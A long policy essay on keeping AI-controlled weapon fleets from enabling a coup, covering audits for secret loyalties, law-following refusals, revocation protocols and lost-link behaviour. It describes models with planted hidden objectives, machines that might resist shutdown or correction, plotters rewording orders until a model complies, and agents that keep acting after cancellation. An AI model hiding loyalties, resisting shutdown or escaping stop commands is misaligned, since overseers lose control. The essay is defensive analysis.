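Audits can sometimes detect a model's hidden aims. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model, without access to its internal workings or training data, did not. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), covers 56 models with planted behaviours, some of them secret geopolitical loyalties. The models did not disclose these behaviours when asked directly, and an AI auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted them.

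These experiments probably make detection look easier than it would be for a weapon. The 2025 teams knew there was something to find, and the researchers were not defending their own power. Forethought expects detection to be hardest when the developer is technically far ahead of its inspectors.

### Independent audits and several suppliers

An independent auditor should have the same access the three successful teams had, including to the model itself and its training data. Forethought would also give auditors the training code, and wants security strong enough to stop even a company's senior executives from tampering. The state also has to confirm that each machine runs the version the auditors examined. Every update creates a new version, so a fleet that is updated weekly but audited yearly spends most of the year running software that no auditor has examined.

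An audit result is easy to misread. Suppose one model in 100 has a secret loyalty, and an audit catches three-quarters of such models but also wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. A clean result lowers the chance of a secret loyalty from 1% to about 0.3%. A flag raises it from 1% to only about 13%, so inspectors would investigate six or seven false alarms for every real case. Without the time and money to do this, they will learn to dismiss the alarms.

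Using several suppliers limits the damage when an audit misses a disloyal one. If one supplier in 100 is disloyal, splitting an order for 1,000 machines equally among five suppliers instead of buying from one raises the chance that at least one is disloyal from 1% to about 5%, but a disloyal supplier would control only 200 machines. As with dividing command, whether this is worthwhile depends on how many machines a coup would take. Splitting the order doesn't help if all five suppliers build on the same base model and inherit the same disloyalty from it, as they could.

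The White House also favours several suppliers, though its concern is that one might withdraw. It reports that in May 2026 the Pentagon agreed with eight AI companies to use their AI on its classified networks. Eight contracts provide little protection against a withdrawal if each weapon works with only one company's model. A state can test this by replacing the model in ten drones during an exercise and timing how long it takes until they can fly a mission again.

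## Deciding which orders the machines must refuse

Signature checks cannot stop a rightful commander from giving a criminal order. Armies have so far relied on the people who receive such an order to refuse it.

### The soldier's duty

Soldiers must obey lawful orders. In most armies they must also refuse manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that any reasonable person would recognise as criminal, such as an order to shoot prisoners. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that American soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders even from the president. Refusing an order is riskier when it is less obviously unlawful, because US military law presumes that orders are lawful, and a soldier who refuses one and turns out to be wrong can go to prison.

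Soldiers practise obedience every day but may never receive an order they ought to refuse. South Korea's declaration of martial law in December 2024 was its first since 1979 (Won 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*), so almost nobody in uniform at the time can have served under martial law before.

### Seoul, 3 December 2024

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10.30 pm, during a long dispute with the opposition majority in the National Assembly. The constitution lets the Assembly demand an end to martial law, so Yoon had to prevent a vote. The Constitutional Court later described what he did in a ruling translated in Korea Pro's *Full text* (2025). He sent troops to the Assembly, where some broke windows to get in. He phoned the national police chief six times, and police sealed off the grounds, so some members had to climb over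 walls. He ordered the army's Special Warfare Command to "break down the doors and drag out the people inside" before enough members had arrived to vote.

Kwak Jong-geun, who led the Special Warfare Command, told lawmakers that the order came directly from President Yoon (The Korea Times, 2025). One of Kwak's brigade commanders testified that Kwak passed it on by secure phone between 12.50 and 1 am and suggested cutting off the electricity if necessary (Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sanghyun, Commander of the 1st Airborne Brigade, Testifies*). Lee Jin-woo, who led the Capital Defense Command, told a court that Yoon had given him a similar order (Asia Business Daily's *Former Capital Defense Commander Jinwoo Lee*).

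The soldiers never dragged anyone out. At about 1 am, 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it a few hours later. The Constitutional Court found that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police, meaning slow compliance rather than open refusal.

It can be hard to tell the two apart, or to tell either from obedience. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun testified that Lee had ordered him to enter the building and pull out members (Asia Business Daily's *'Martial Law Commander' Jo Seong-hyeon*). Cho told troops not to cross Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly's island, and ICONnect's *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* lists him among the "hidden heroes". But in August 2026 special prosecutors indicted him for taking part in the insurrection, arguing that his conduct "cannot be seen as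 refusal of orders" (Asia Business Daily's *"Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge"*). Herald Business' *Cho Seong-hyeon faces insurrection charges for relaying order to deploy troops* reports that they have evidence he relayed the order to deploy and told the troops at the bridge to leave their guns in the vehicles and take batons. Both accounts could be partly true, since an officer may comply just enough to avoid punishment while trying not to do harm.

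### What obedient machines would have changed

Fully obedient machines would not have held back in this way. But they might still have failed to drag anyone out, because Kwak passed on the order only minutes before the vote. Blocking the entrances from 10.30 pm would have been easier and might have been enough, since the Assembly needed 151 votes and only 190 members got in. The soldiers withdrew after the vote, but machines that obeyed only the president would have stayed until he recalled them.

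Obedient machines would also have made the plot easier to prepare. According to Financial News (2026), prosecutors allege that Yeo In-hyung, then head of military counterintelligence, had generals screened in 2024 and kept opponents of martial law from promotion. If so, the planners spent months trying to make sure that the right people would obey, and with machines they could have skipped much of that work.

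Hesitation was only one reason Yoon's power grab failed. Crowds also got in the way, and AP's *Former South Korean President Yoon receives life sentence for imposing martial law* (2026) calls it poorly planned. The court that sentenced Yoon in February 2026 found that he had conspired with his defence minister to paralyse parliament (Cyprus Mail's *S Korea's ex-president Yoon jailed for life over insurrection* (2026)).

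On 4 December 2026 an appeals court sentenced Yoon to 23 years in a separate case, over covert drone flights into Pyongyang around October 2024, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). The charge was that he wanted to provoke North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Because much of what made the order criminal was its purpose, a crew launching the drones could easily have taken the flights for an ordinary secret mission, and so could a machine that judged the order only by its content.

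### Three ways to build a machine that takes orders

Under full obedience, a machine carries out any order that has valid signatures and falls within the sender's authority. The best argument for this is democratic. Voters elect a president and legislators write the laws, but nobody elects a drone's software, so people should decide what is lawful and answer for it. Full obedience also makes machines predictable in battle and leaves an enemy no rules for refusing orders to exploit. The US government wants its weapons to follow the chain of command. *Speed Over Caution* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) explains that NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons, partly to ensure this. But following the chain of command need not mean obeying criminal orders, since soldiers are supposed to follow it and still refuse such orders. A fully obedient fleet under one person's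 command is also loyal to that person alone, which makes a coup easier.

A machine with fixed limits obeys authenticated orders except those that cross boundaries written beforehand. For example, it might refuse to carry weapons within two kilometres of the legislature without a court's signature. Inspectors can test such a limit, commanders can plan around it, and it works without a radio link. The software only checks whether a location is inside the boundary, so no argument can change the result. But the limits cover only what their authors foresaw.

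A machine with legal judgement compares each order with the law, and refuses any that seems unlawful or refers it to a person. This can catch abuses that the machine's designers didn't foresee. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who punishes a rude prisoner by forging a doctor's note, so that the pharmacy withholds medicine the prisoner needs to save their eyesight. Few designers would think to write a fixed limit for that, but software able to apply the law on prisoners' medical care could detect the problem.

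### The argument for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues make the fullest case for legal judgement. They contrast two kinds of loyal AI agent. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever this serves the person it works for and the risk of getting caught is low enough. A law-following AI serves the same person but refuses to act illegally.

The argument starts from how the law treats human agents. Employees' duty to obey covers only lawful instructions, and they remain personally liable for crimes they commit on orders. This works because people have their own reasons to obey the law, including fear of prison. An AI agent has no such fear, and immunity often protects the officials who direct it. Punishment is therefore a weak deterrent in government, which leaves the option of building respect for the law into the agent. Similarly, the law already allows corporations to form only for lawful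 purposes.

In their military example, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of AI agents to assassinate her opponent. She sends the order through an AI adviser that can transmit commands directly, so no human has to agree to it or even hear it. This channel was built for crises in which she cannot reach the defence secretary.

O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring AI agents to obey the core of constitutional and criminal law, and do not ask for perfect obedience to every law. They would have governments deploy only agents that have been shown to follow the law. They prefer law to a list of moral values because elected legislatures make it and courts can settle disputes about it. A cheap drone's onboard software would probably be worse at legal reasoning than the agents they discuss, which can do anything a human expert can do at a computer.

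### Objections and replies

The law is often unclear at the moment of decision. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) quotes a view that "no abstract calculations" of that advantage are possible. A weapon that wrongly refused to attack a lawful target could get allied soldiers killed. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to apply to machines. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having the machine predict how a court would rule, but many rules that bind governments are never tested in court.

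The best reply is to hold machines to the soldier's standard, so that they refuse only manifestly unlawful orders and refer doubtful ones to a person. Even this could produce too many false alarms. Suppose one order in 10,000 is manifestly unlawful, and the software catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of lawful orders. It would raise more than 100 false alarms for each unlawful order it caught, and commanders would soon override its warnings without reading them. The software would do much better on rare and dangerous orders, such as those to use force inside the country. If one in 20 of those were unlawful, about 83% of its flags would be correct at the same error rates. Its legal judgement is therefore better suited to such orders than to every strike on a battlefield.

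A ruler can also change the law or appear to change it. Yoon's martial law decree banned the National Assembly's activities, so a machine that treated the latest decree as law would have classed the members climbing the Assembly's walls to get in as offenders. The Constitutional Court did not rule against the decree until four months later. In the United States, the president can issue legal interpretations that bind the executive branch, and O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether machines could refuse to follow one.

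Machines can avoid part of this problem by ranking the constitution above decrees and checking whether a decree followed the required procedure. Yoon's decree did not follow it, because the prime minister and the relevant ministers had not countersigned. A machine could check for countersignatures as easily as it checks a commander's signature, but it would struggle to judge whether the country was in crisis. These checks don't protect against a leader who controls the legislature and changes the law properly, or against harmful orders that are already legal. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an AI engineer trained to follow any legal instruction becomes willing to build secret loyalties into its successor.

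If courts have the last word and one judge's ruling could change how every machine interprets the law, that judge would be a tempting target for pressure, and an honest mistake would spread to the whole fleet. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending disputes over how the machines should interpret the law to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

An enemy could exploit the machines' legal judgement by making lawful attacks look illegal, for example by painting a red cross on a missile launcher. This trick also works on people, but with machines it could fool a whole fleet at once. A machine can ask its operator, who may have other evidence about the launcher. If the link is jammed, the machine will have to let the target go. That is tolerable for most targets but not for an incoming missile, so machines should probably shoot down missiles without any legal assessment.

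The most worrying objection is that a machine able to refuse orders might also refuse correction. It could classify a shutdown order as unlawful, or act against its commander because it calculated that the law required this. The usual reply is to limit refusal to withholding an action. The machine may decline to attack, but it may not detain the person who gave the order, take over other machines or resist a shutdown.

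This rule is good but has two gaps. A plotter could abuse it by ordering the machines that guard the legislature to stand down. Correcting a machine can also mean updating its software, which could remove its ability to refuse. Shutdown orders should therefore need only one authorised person, while changes to the refusal software should need joint approval that includes someone the head of state cannot dismiss.

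### A head of state sends machines to the legislature

Suppose the head of state orders 200 armed machines to surround the legislature and let nobody in, and their commander then orders them back to base. The table shows how each design would respond to the first order before the commander intervenes, as well as two variations.

| Design | "Surround the legislature and let nobody in" | The same plan, worded as "protect the legislature from rioters" | A lawful order to defend the legislature from a real attack |
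|---|---|---|---|
| Full obedience | Machines surround it | Machines surround it | Machines defend it |
| Fixed limits | Machines stop two kilometres away | Machines stop two kilometres away | Machines wait for a court's signature |
| Legal judgement | Machines refuse | Machines probably go, and may withdraw when told to turn members away | Machines defend it, unless they misjudge the order |

Under full obedience, the commander's countermand is as authentic as the original order, so the result depends on which order takes precedence. If it is the order from the higher rank, the machines surround the legislature. If it is the latest order, the head of state and the commander can keep countermanding each other until one of them loses the link. If the machines accept orders only from their own commander and operators, the head of state must first replace the commander, which takes time and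 attracts attention.

Fixed limits keep the machines out of the protected area whatever the commander does. But the head of state could order them to block the bridges and main roads outside it, which might keep out just as many members. Whether the commander countermands that order would then matter as much as it does under full obedience.

A machine that cannot determine whether an order is legal would normally refer it up the chain of command, but here the person at the top gave the order. The referral has to go to someone outside the chain, such as a court, and the machines have to stay where they are until they receive an answer.

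The commander would prevail under all three designs if any commander could halt the machines below them and the head of state could not restart those machines alone. This rule would do harm if an honest head of state sent machines to guard the legislature and a disloyal commander recalled them. The legislature would lose that protection, but police and citizens could still defend it. That mistake seems less dangerous than letting one person surround the legislature with machines.

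The designs work best together. A few fixed limits should cover the most serious cases, such as armed machines near the legislature. Within those limits, the machines should obey their own commanders, and an order to halt should take priority over an order to act. Legal judgement can add reasons to refuse, but should never permit something the fixed limits forbid.

### Do AI models refuse?

Legal judgement is useful only if the software refuses the right orders. The most relevant recent test is *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which gave 24 American and Chinese language models 576 requests for help with shifting power. In some requests the user would gain power without taking it from anyone, in others somebody else would lose power without the user gaining any, and in the rest the user would take power from another party. The researchers sent each request once, with the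 models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. Another AI model judged the answers and agreed with the majority of human annotators on 88% of a sample of 60.

| Request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Gain power without taking it from anyone | 3.1% |
| Reduce someone else's power | 14.5% |
| Take power from another party | 23.6% |
| Take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| Take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
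| Requests that shift no power but that models often refuse | 20.3% |

The models became more cautious as more people stood to lose power, but they still gave some help with nearly 59% of the requests to take power from a society. Helping was often reasonable, because the requests did not say how the user would take power, and some were about fiction or academic life.

The differences between models may matter more to a buyer. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.3% to 35.2%, and models that often refused power grabs also tended to refuse the requests that shifted no power. A high refusal rate may reflect general caution more than good judgement about power. Many models also refused much more often in some languages than in others, so a plotter might succeed by translating an order. The odds of refusing a power grab roughly doubled when the requester claimed to be an AI agent, which is encouraging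 for cases like the 2032 example, where the president's order arrives through another AI system.

*InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models on a narrower kind of abuse, requests for help with propaganda. The requests, worded in four ways, drew on more than 2,100 real operations linked to authoritarian states. Most of the models helped at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claim more harmful.

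Both tests used written requests to language models. Neither test put a model in charge of machines or gave it an order signed by a real president, which might be harder to refuse than a stranger's message. A state buying an armed fleet should run its own test with matched pairs of orders, such as one to keep attackers out of the legislature and one to keep its members out. The software should refuse only the second. If it refuses all of 300 varied unlawful orders, the state can be 95% confident that it would obey fewer than 1% of similar ones.

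Even a 1% failure rate is too high if a plotter can keep rewording an order. Someone who tries 100 wordings, each with an independent 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of finding one that works. When the machines first refuse a grave order, they should therefore report it to someone outside the chain of command and refuse similar orders until that person has reviewed the refusal.

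## Taking authority back

If a reviewer outside the chain of command finds that a commander gave a criminal order, the state will want to take away that commander's authority. Most revocations have more ordinary causes, such as a stolen control station or a commander's move to another post. Whatever the cause, the state has to withdraw the authority, decide what happens to everyone who was delegated part of it, and confirm that the withdrawal worked.

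### Why a stop command is not enough

Suppose the top authority dismisses a commander and shuts down the commander's control station. The shutdown does not stop three of the commander's drones that are already approaching their targets, recall an order that a relay aircraft is carrying to six more drones out of radio range, or cancel the grants that ten operators hold until the end of their shift.

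Software agents already have this problem. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) describes a coding assistant that starts 50 sub-agents, each with credentials valid for an hour. The assistant begins to produce insecure code and its operator shuts it down, but the sub-agents keep installing that code until their credentials expire.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout controls in six widely used frameworks for building agents and found that none of the six reliably prevented further effects. Some tasks acted after the framework had reported them cancelled. In all five frameworks that ask for approval before an action, the request paused only one branch of the work, so a parallel branch could act before the operator answered. If a fleet's control software had the same fault, an operator could reject an attack by two drones after one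 had already fired. When Khan ran live language models in one framework, the fault occurred in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models took such steps one at a time, so the fault did not appear.

Some frameworks offer even less. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and the number of steps, according to *Airlock* (2026). A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, can cancel tasks only one by one and does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed.

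Khan's remedy is to route every action through a gate outside the agent's software. The gate blocked every violation in the tests and added about a millisecond to each action. On a drone, it would be a separate controller between the flight computer and the weapon. It would work only if the flight computer had no other way to fire.

### Three choices when withdrawing a grant

Hagström, Jajodia and colleagues (2001), in *Revocations*, classified revocations by three choices, which give eight kinds in all.

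| Choice | Narrow version | Wide version |
|---|---|---|
| Does the withdrawal cascade? | Only the commander loses authority | Everyone who received authority from the commander loses it too |
| Does it override grants from others? | The commander keeps authority that came from someone else | The commander also loses grants from people whose own authority depends on the revoker |
| Does it block later grants? | Another superior may grant the authority again | A standing prohibition cancels any new grant until someone lifts it |

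The right kind of revocation depends on the reason for it. If a commander is promoted, the ten operators should keep working, so the revocation should not cascade to them, although someone else must take over responsibility for them. If a commander has plotted a coup, the state should choose the wide version of all three. If a control station is stolen, its key should be permanently blocked, and its operator, who has done nothing wrong, should get a new one.

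Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, in *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete*, found a gap in the 2001 definition of revocation that blocks later grants. In some cases, a person could get access even though every chain of grants leading to them ran through somebody who had prohibited their access. A safer definition closes the gap but makes working out who has access NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. The problem becomes easy again if everyone has exactly one superior, as in the fleet of 1,000, which is a good reason to keep the chain of command simple.

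But real fleets will share machines. Suppose two commanders have each authorised the same scout drone to photograph a valley, and the state dismisses one of them. A simple cascading revocation would ground the scout, even though the other commander's grant is still valid. A cascade can also revoke too little, for example by stopping at the edge of one organisation and missing a drone on loan to an ally.

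Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, give a rule that avoids both errors:

revoked = reach(G) \ reach(G \ R)

G is the whole network of grants, R is the set of withdrawn grants, and the backslash means "without". "Reach" means all the people and machines that can trace their authority to the top through at least one unbroken chain. Those that lose authority are the ones that could trace it before the withdrawal but cannot afterwards. In 500 recorded runs of agent software, the rule preserved the authority of a shared agent in all 320 cases where the agent still had a valid grant that a simple cascade would have ignored.

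Software has to apply this rule to all simultaneous withdrawals at once. If the state dismisses both commanders and the software handles each dismissal separately, each check will find that the scout still has a grant from the other commander. The scout will then keep an authority that nobody now grants it. The rule also assumes that any one grant is enough, so it does not fit cases that require joint approval.

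### Revocation lists, online checks and leases

A machine can detect that its authority has been revoked by receiving a list of cancelled keys or by checking with a server before each action. If the authority was granted as a lease, the machine needs no message, because the lease expires on its own.

| Method | Delay when the link works | What happens when the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Until the next list arrives | The machine keeps trusting the cancelled key |
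| Online check | Almost none | The machine must either stop or act without an answer |
| Lease | Up to the length of the lease | Authority ends when the lease runs out |

Connected cars are a useful comparison because they sign the road warnings they send one another, and a faulty or malicious car can cause an accident. According to *Efficient and Timely Revocation of V2X Credentials* (Scopelliti, Baumann and colleagues, 2024), the American design sends out revocation lists, while the European one lets short-lived certificates expire. Both methods can be slow. Distributing a full list can take longer than a car's whole trip, according to *Scalable & Resilient Vehicle-Centric Certificate Revocation List Distribution in Vehicular Communication Systems* (2020). *A Survey of Security and Privacy Issues in V2X Communication Systems* (2022) reports that a car with a week's supply of certificates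 can keep sending false warnings for up to seven days after its revocation. A car with a three-year supply would not need to request more certificates during that time.

Deochake proposes a very short lease. Each superior agent signs a "heartbeat" every ten seconds, and every agent below it must show a recent one before it can act. If the superior stops, its subordinates lose their authority within about 40 seconds, even if nobody can reach them. In a test with 49 agents on four levels, the cut-off reached all of them within the predicted time. The disadvantage is that subordinates cannot distinguish a superior whose link is jammed from one that has been revoked. Heartbeats also fail against someone who steals the superior's signing key, because the thief can keep producing them.

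An enemy might let renewals through and block only the revocation messages. Scopelliti and colleagues found that earlier designs for cars had not dealt with this attack. *Formal Analysis of V2X Revocation Protocols* (2017) describes one answer, which is to put revocations inside the heartbeats so that an enemy cannot block them separately. Scopelliti and colleagues' own design limits how long revocation can take, even if an attacker drops or delays messages. It requires each car to have a protected chip but not a trustworthy clock, an arrangement that would also suit drones that an enemy might capture.

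Restoring a backup can also undo a revocation. If a technician repairs a drone by restoring last month's software and data, the drone may recover a grant of authority that the state has since withdrawn. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) includes protection for software agents against this kind of rollback. A drone could get similar protection by storing its latest epoch number, which rises with each change of authority, in a chip that a restored backup cannot overwrite.

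A fleet should combine revocation messages, which can quickly reach most machines, with leases, which limit how long the rest stay dangerous. While investigators are still unsure about a commander, the state can restrict that commander's branch without revoking it, as *Agent-ZTA* proposes for agents that may be compromised. The commander's 200 machines might keep the right to survey but lose the right to attack.

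### Establishing that authority has ended

A confirmation that a revocation message arrived is weak evidence that the revocation worked. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, sent a revocation to two receivers, each meant to pass it on to four gateways controlling access to files and databases. Both receivers confirmed and stored the message, but the researchers had cut the second one's link to its gateways. Those four gateways then allowed all 112 requests sent to them, out of 225 in total. The proportion doesn't measure how often this would happen, since the researchers chose which links to cut. Similarly, a commander's screen could show "revocation delivered" while 20 machines beyond a broken relay continued to attack.

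Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, designed a protocol for establishing that one source of authority can cause no further effects. Applied to a dismissed commander whose grants carry epoch number 7, it would work as follows:

1. **Retire the old epoch.** A permanent record marks epoch 7 as retired and raises the counter to 8. It also fixes the list of machines, radio channels and unfinished messages that the revocation has to cover.
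2. **Bar new grants.** From then on, nobody can issue, extend or pass on authority under epoch 7.
3. **Fence every point where an effect can occur.** Each weapon's controller learns of the revocation and begins to reject orders under epoch 7. For any attack it accepted before that moment, it issues a signed receipt.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Every order sent before the revocation has its own number and must end in one of three ways: a listed machine accepted it, a fence rejected it, or it expired.
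5. **Preserve independent authority.** A machine that also holds a sufficient grant from another commander may continue the same task under that grant, after a recorded switch. If its authority required both commanders, it has to stop.
6. **Give a verdict.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "cannot tell".

The fence is necessary because retiring the epoch at first changes only the top authority's records. A drone that hasn't yet been notified may still accept an order under the retired epoch a minute later. The protocol allows for this delay but requires a receipt for each such order.

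The protocol has to track messages separately because a relay and a drone can both report accurately and still leave out an order in transit. A relay that has just sent its last order may report that it has none left, while the drone reports that it has received none because the order has not arrived yet. The protocol matches each order sent to the one received by its message number, since a lost order and a duplicated one would cancel out in a simple count.

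Suppose 188 of the dismissed commander's 200 machines have installed the fence and accounted for their orders, three are known to have unfinished tasks under the old authority, and jamming has silenced the other nine. The verdict is "not stopped", because known activity outweighs missing evidence. Once the three have finished or turned back, the verdict becomes "cannot tell". Waiting can change that to "stopped" only if the nine machines' leases expire, their clocks are trustworthy, and the leases cover everything the machines might still do under the old authority.

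Zhu and Wang proved that, if their assumptions hold, the protocol never wrongly reports "stopped". They also tested it in 17 scenarios, and all came out as expected. The most useful scenarios compared ways of handling the same scheduled action. The action still took effect in both runs where the controller only cancelled the task, and in the one run that retired the epoch without a fence. The system rejected the action in both runs with a fence. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected all 44 records that Zhu and Wang had deliberately made faulty.

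These results show that the logic works in software. They are much weaker evidence that it would work in a fleet, because the tests ran locally, recorded actions instead of carrying them out, and used no radio links or outside services. The proof also assumes that the list of machines and channels is complete, and that nobody has stolen the signing keys or tampered with the weapons' controllers, which an enemy who captures drones will try to do.

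The protocol's most important omission is physical effects. If a drone releases a missile one second before its fence goes up, the protocol counts the missile as accounted for and can report "stopped" while it is still in the air. The protocol also doesn't undo earlier damage or recover pictures that a scout has already sent. The fleet therefore needs a second list of every weapon already released, showing whether anyone can still divert or disable it, before anyone treats "stopped" as safe.

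### How long a lease should last

Suppose each of the 1,000 machines has a 15-minute lease and tries to renew it every five minutes. Each successful renewal resets the lease to 15 minutes, so it runs out only after three failures in a row. For simplicity, assume only that a machine whose lease has run out can't use its weapon until a renewal succeeds.

If each renewal fails independently with probability 0.2, the chance of three failures in a row is 0.2³, or 0.008, so about eight machines in a fleet of 1,000 are disarmed at any moment. If jamming raises the failure rate to 0.6, the chance rises to 0.216 and about 216 are disarmed.

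A dismissed commander may keep control of machines for up to 15 minutes if the revocation message cannot reach them. The table shows how this limit would change under other lease lengths, with renewal still every five minutes.

| Lease | Disarmed at a failure rate of 0.2 | Disarmed at a failure rate of 0.6 | Longest a dismissed commander can keep an unreachable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 200 | 600 | 5 minutes |
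| 10 minutes | 40 | 360 | 10 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 216 | 15 minutes |
| 30 minutes | fewer than 1 | 47 | 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | fewer than 1 | 2 | 60 minutes |

More frequent renewal avoids the trade-off only if attempts fail independently of one another. In that case, if machines with a 15-minute lease tried every minute, 15 attempts would have to fail in a row to disarm a machine, and even at a failure rate of 0.6 fewer than one machine would be disarmed on average. Under jamming, though, failures often won't be independent. A jammer that covers one commander's whole area can cut off all 200 machines there, however often they try. To disarm them, an enemy then has to keep jamming for at most the length of the lease.

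Rearming machines by hand would also take up operators' time. Even at a failure rate of 0.2, leases would run out about 600 times during an eight-hour shift, interrupting each operator about 12 times. At 0.6, each operator would be interrupted about 165 times, which is unworkable for someone who also has to judge targets. A machine should therefore rearm itself when a valid renewal arrives, as long as the renewal shows that its commander still holds office.

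The best lease length depends on where the machines are. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about eight kilometres in five minutes and 25 in 15. Near the capital, a disloyal commander could do the most harm with a few extra minutes, and foreign jamming is less likely in peacetime. A five-minute lease, renewed every minute, makes sense there. At a distant front, jamming is common and a dismissed commander's machines are far from the government, so 30 minutes may be better. The machines would have to switch to the shorter limit as soon as they entered the capital region. Otherwise a plotter could renew a long lease at the front and then fly them to the capital.

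Renewals must also come from a level above the commander, because the commander's own station could keep issuing them after the dismissal. The delays before authority expires must not add up along the chain either. If the commander, the operator and the lead machine could each pass on a new 15-minute grant just before losing their own authority, the last machine might stay armed for an hour. The narrowing rule prevents this, because no grant can outlast the one above it.

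Leases work best as a backstop to revocation messages. If each message to a machine fails independently with probability 0.6 and the top authority sends one every minute, five attempts will still miss about 16 of the dismissed commander's 200 machines. The 15-minute limit matters mainly for those 16 and for any group that a jammer has cut off completely.

### Who can revoke the top authority

Every method so far relies on someone who outranks the person losing authority. Nobody in the chain of command outranks the top authority, and Deochake explicitly leaves an attack on the root of the hierarchy out of scope. If the machines trust only the top authority's key, a usurper who holds that key can renew every lease indefinitely.

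Email encryption offers a partial precedent. The OpenPGP standard had a feature, now deprecated, that let the owner of a key name someone else who could revoke it. *Revocation in OpenPGP* (2023), a draft for the IETF, which sets internet standards, warns that naming someone reveals whom the owner trusts and so tells an attacker whom to target. Secrecy matters less for a state, since everyone knows which court or legislature can remove a leader. But the people named could still be targeted, which is a reason to name several.

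The state could give revocation keys to five people, chosen by different bodies such as the legislature and the constitutional court, and require three of them to agree to any revocation. The machines would store the matching public keys from the start, and the top authority could not replace them. The revocation keys should only be able to withdraw authority, so that three corrupt holders could paralyse the fleet but not use it to seize power.

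To avoid paralysis in wartime, commanders should continue existing defensive tasks for a limited time, as they would under a deadlocked panel. They should receive no new grants and fly no armed machines over the state's own cities. Someone has to renew their leases during that time, using a caretaker key that can extend existing grants but not widen them.

Taking authority back can also be too slow. In South Korea, an impeachment vote immediately suspends the president until the Constitutional Court decides whether to remove him, but the Assembly did not impeach Yoon until 11 days after he declared martial law. Someone using a fleet to seize power might need only one night, so the three holders should be able to suspend the top authority within minutes. The suspension should end after a few days unless a court confirms it. This would allow a justified suspension to take effect before a trial,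 while limiting the harm from a mistaken or malicious one.

A usurper who controlled the radio network could block the revocation. Similarly, the IETF warns that anyone who handles an OpenPGP certificate can strip out a revocation and leave a key that looks valid. The better design is to require every lease renewal to carry signatures from three of the five holders, issued automatically by servers they control. The holders could then end the top authority's control by switching off their servers, without having to get a message to the machines. Arresting the holders would help the usurper only if at least three servers kept signing.

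This protection also creates a military weakness, because an enemy who destroyed three of the five servers could disarm the whole fleet once its leases ran out. The state can reduce that risk by giving each holder backup servers in different places, but each backup is another machine that a usurper could capture and keep running. It may therefore be wiser to require the holders' signatures only for armed machines inside the country, and to let forces at the front renew their leases without those signatures. A usurper could still command the forces abroad, but would need the holders' consent to bring them home armed.

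## Deciding what machines do when contact is lost

An expired lease locks a machine's weapon, but somebody still has to decide what the machine does before the lease runs out and where it goes afterwards. These decisions have to be made before launch because nobody can send the machine new instructions once the link is dead.

### Five possible behaviours

Designers can choose among five behaviours, and the same machine can have different ones for different places and tasks.

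| Behaviour | Best argument for it | What an enemy gains by jamming | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The owner keeps the machine and nobody gets hurt | The area is clear of machines without a shot | Unfinished missions, and machines that never arrive |
| Land or hold position | The machine is unlikely to do new harm | Time to shoot or capture it | Blocked roads, flat batteries, missing machines |
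| Finish an approved task | A person has already judged the target | Little, unless the target can move or hide in time | A hit on a target that changed after approval, perhaps discovered days later |
| Choose new targets | Jamming no longer protects the enemy | A chance to provoke a massacre with decoys | The wrong people die, and no operator sees it happen |
| Follow a local commander | Someone nearby can see what is going on | A chance to impersonate that commander | Conflicting orders, or valid orders from the wrong person |

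Civilian drones that lose contact usually return home automatically. This works only if the drone can determine its position, and an enemy who can jam its radio may also be able to fake the satellite signals it navigates by. In 2011 an American RQ-170 spy drone came down in Iran almost intact. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had cut the drone's link and then fed it false positions, so that its automatic return ended with a landing in Iran. American officials blamed a malfunction. Either way, a fleet's owner should test whether false signals can misdirect its machines.

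Holding position can cause harm, as when stationary Waymo cars delayed an ambulance during the San Francisco power cut. A small quadcopter also cannot hold for long, since its battery may last only half an hour.

Some weapons can already finish an approved task after losing contact with their operators. Just Security gives the example of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that attacks by crashing into its target. If the connection fails after an operator has selected a target, the drone can keep pursuing it. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators picked the final groups of targets on their screens. The drones could then correct their course and pick out targets by camera, even without a radio signal.

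The main problem with letting machines choose new targets when they lose contact is that anyone with a jammer can trigger this behaviour. A plotter in the state's own army could jam the link and blame the machines for what followed. Loss of contact should therefore only reduce what a machine may do.

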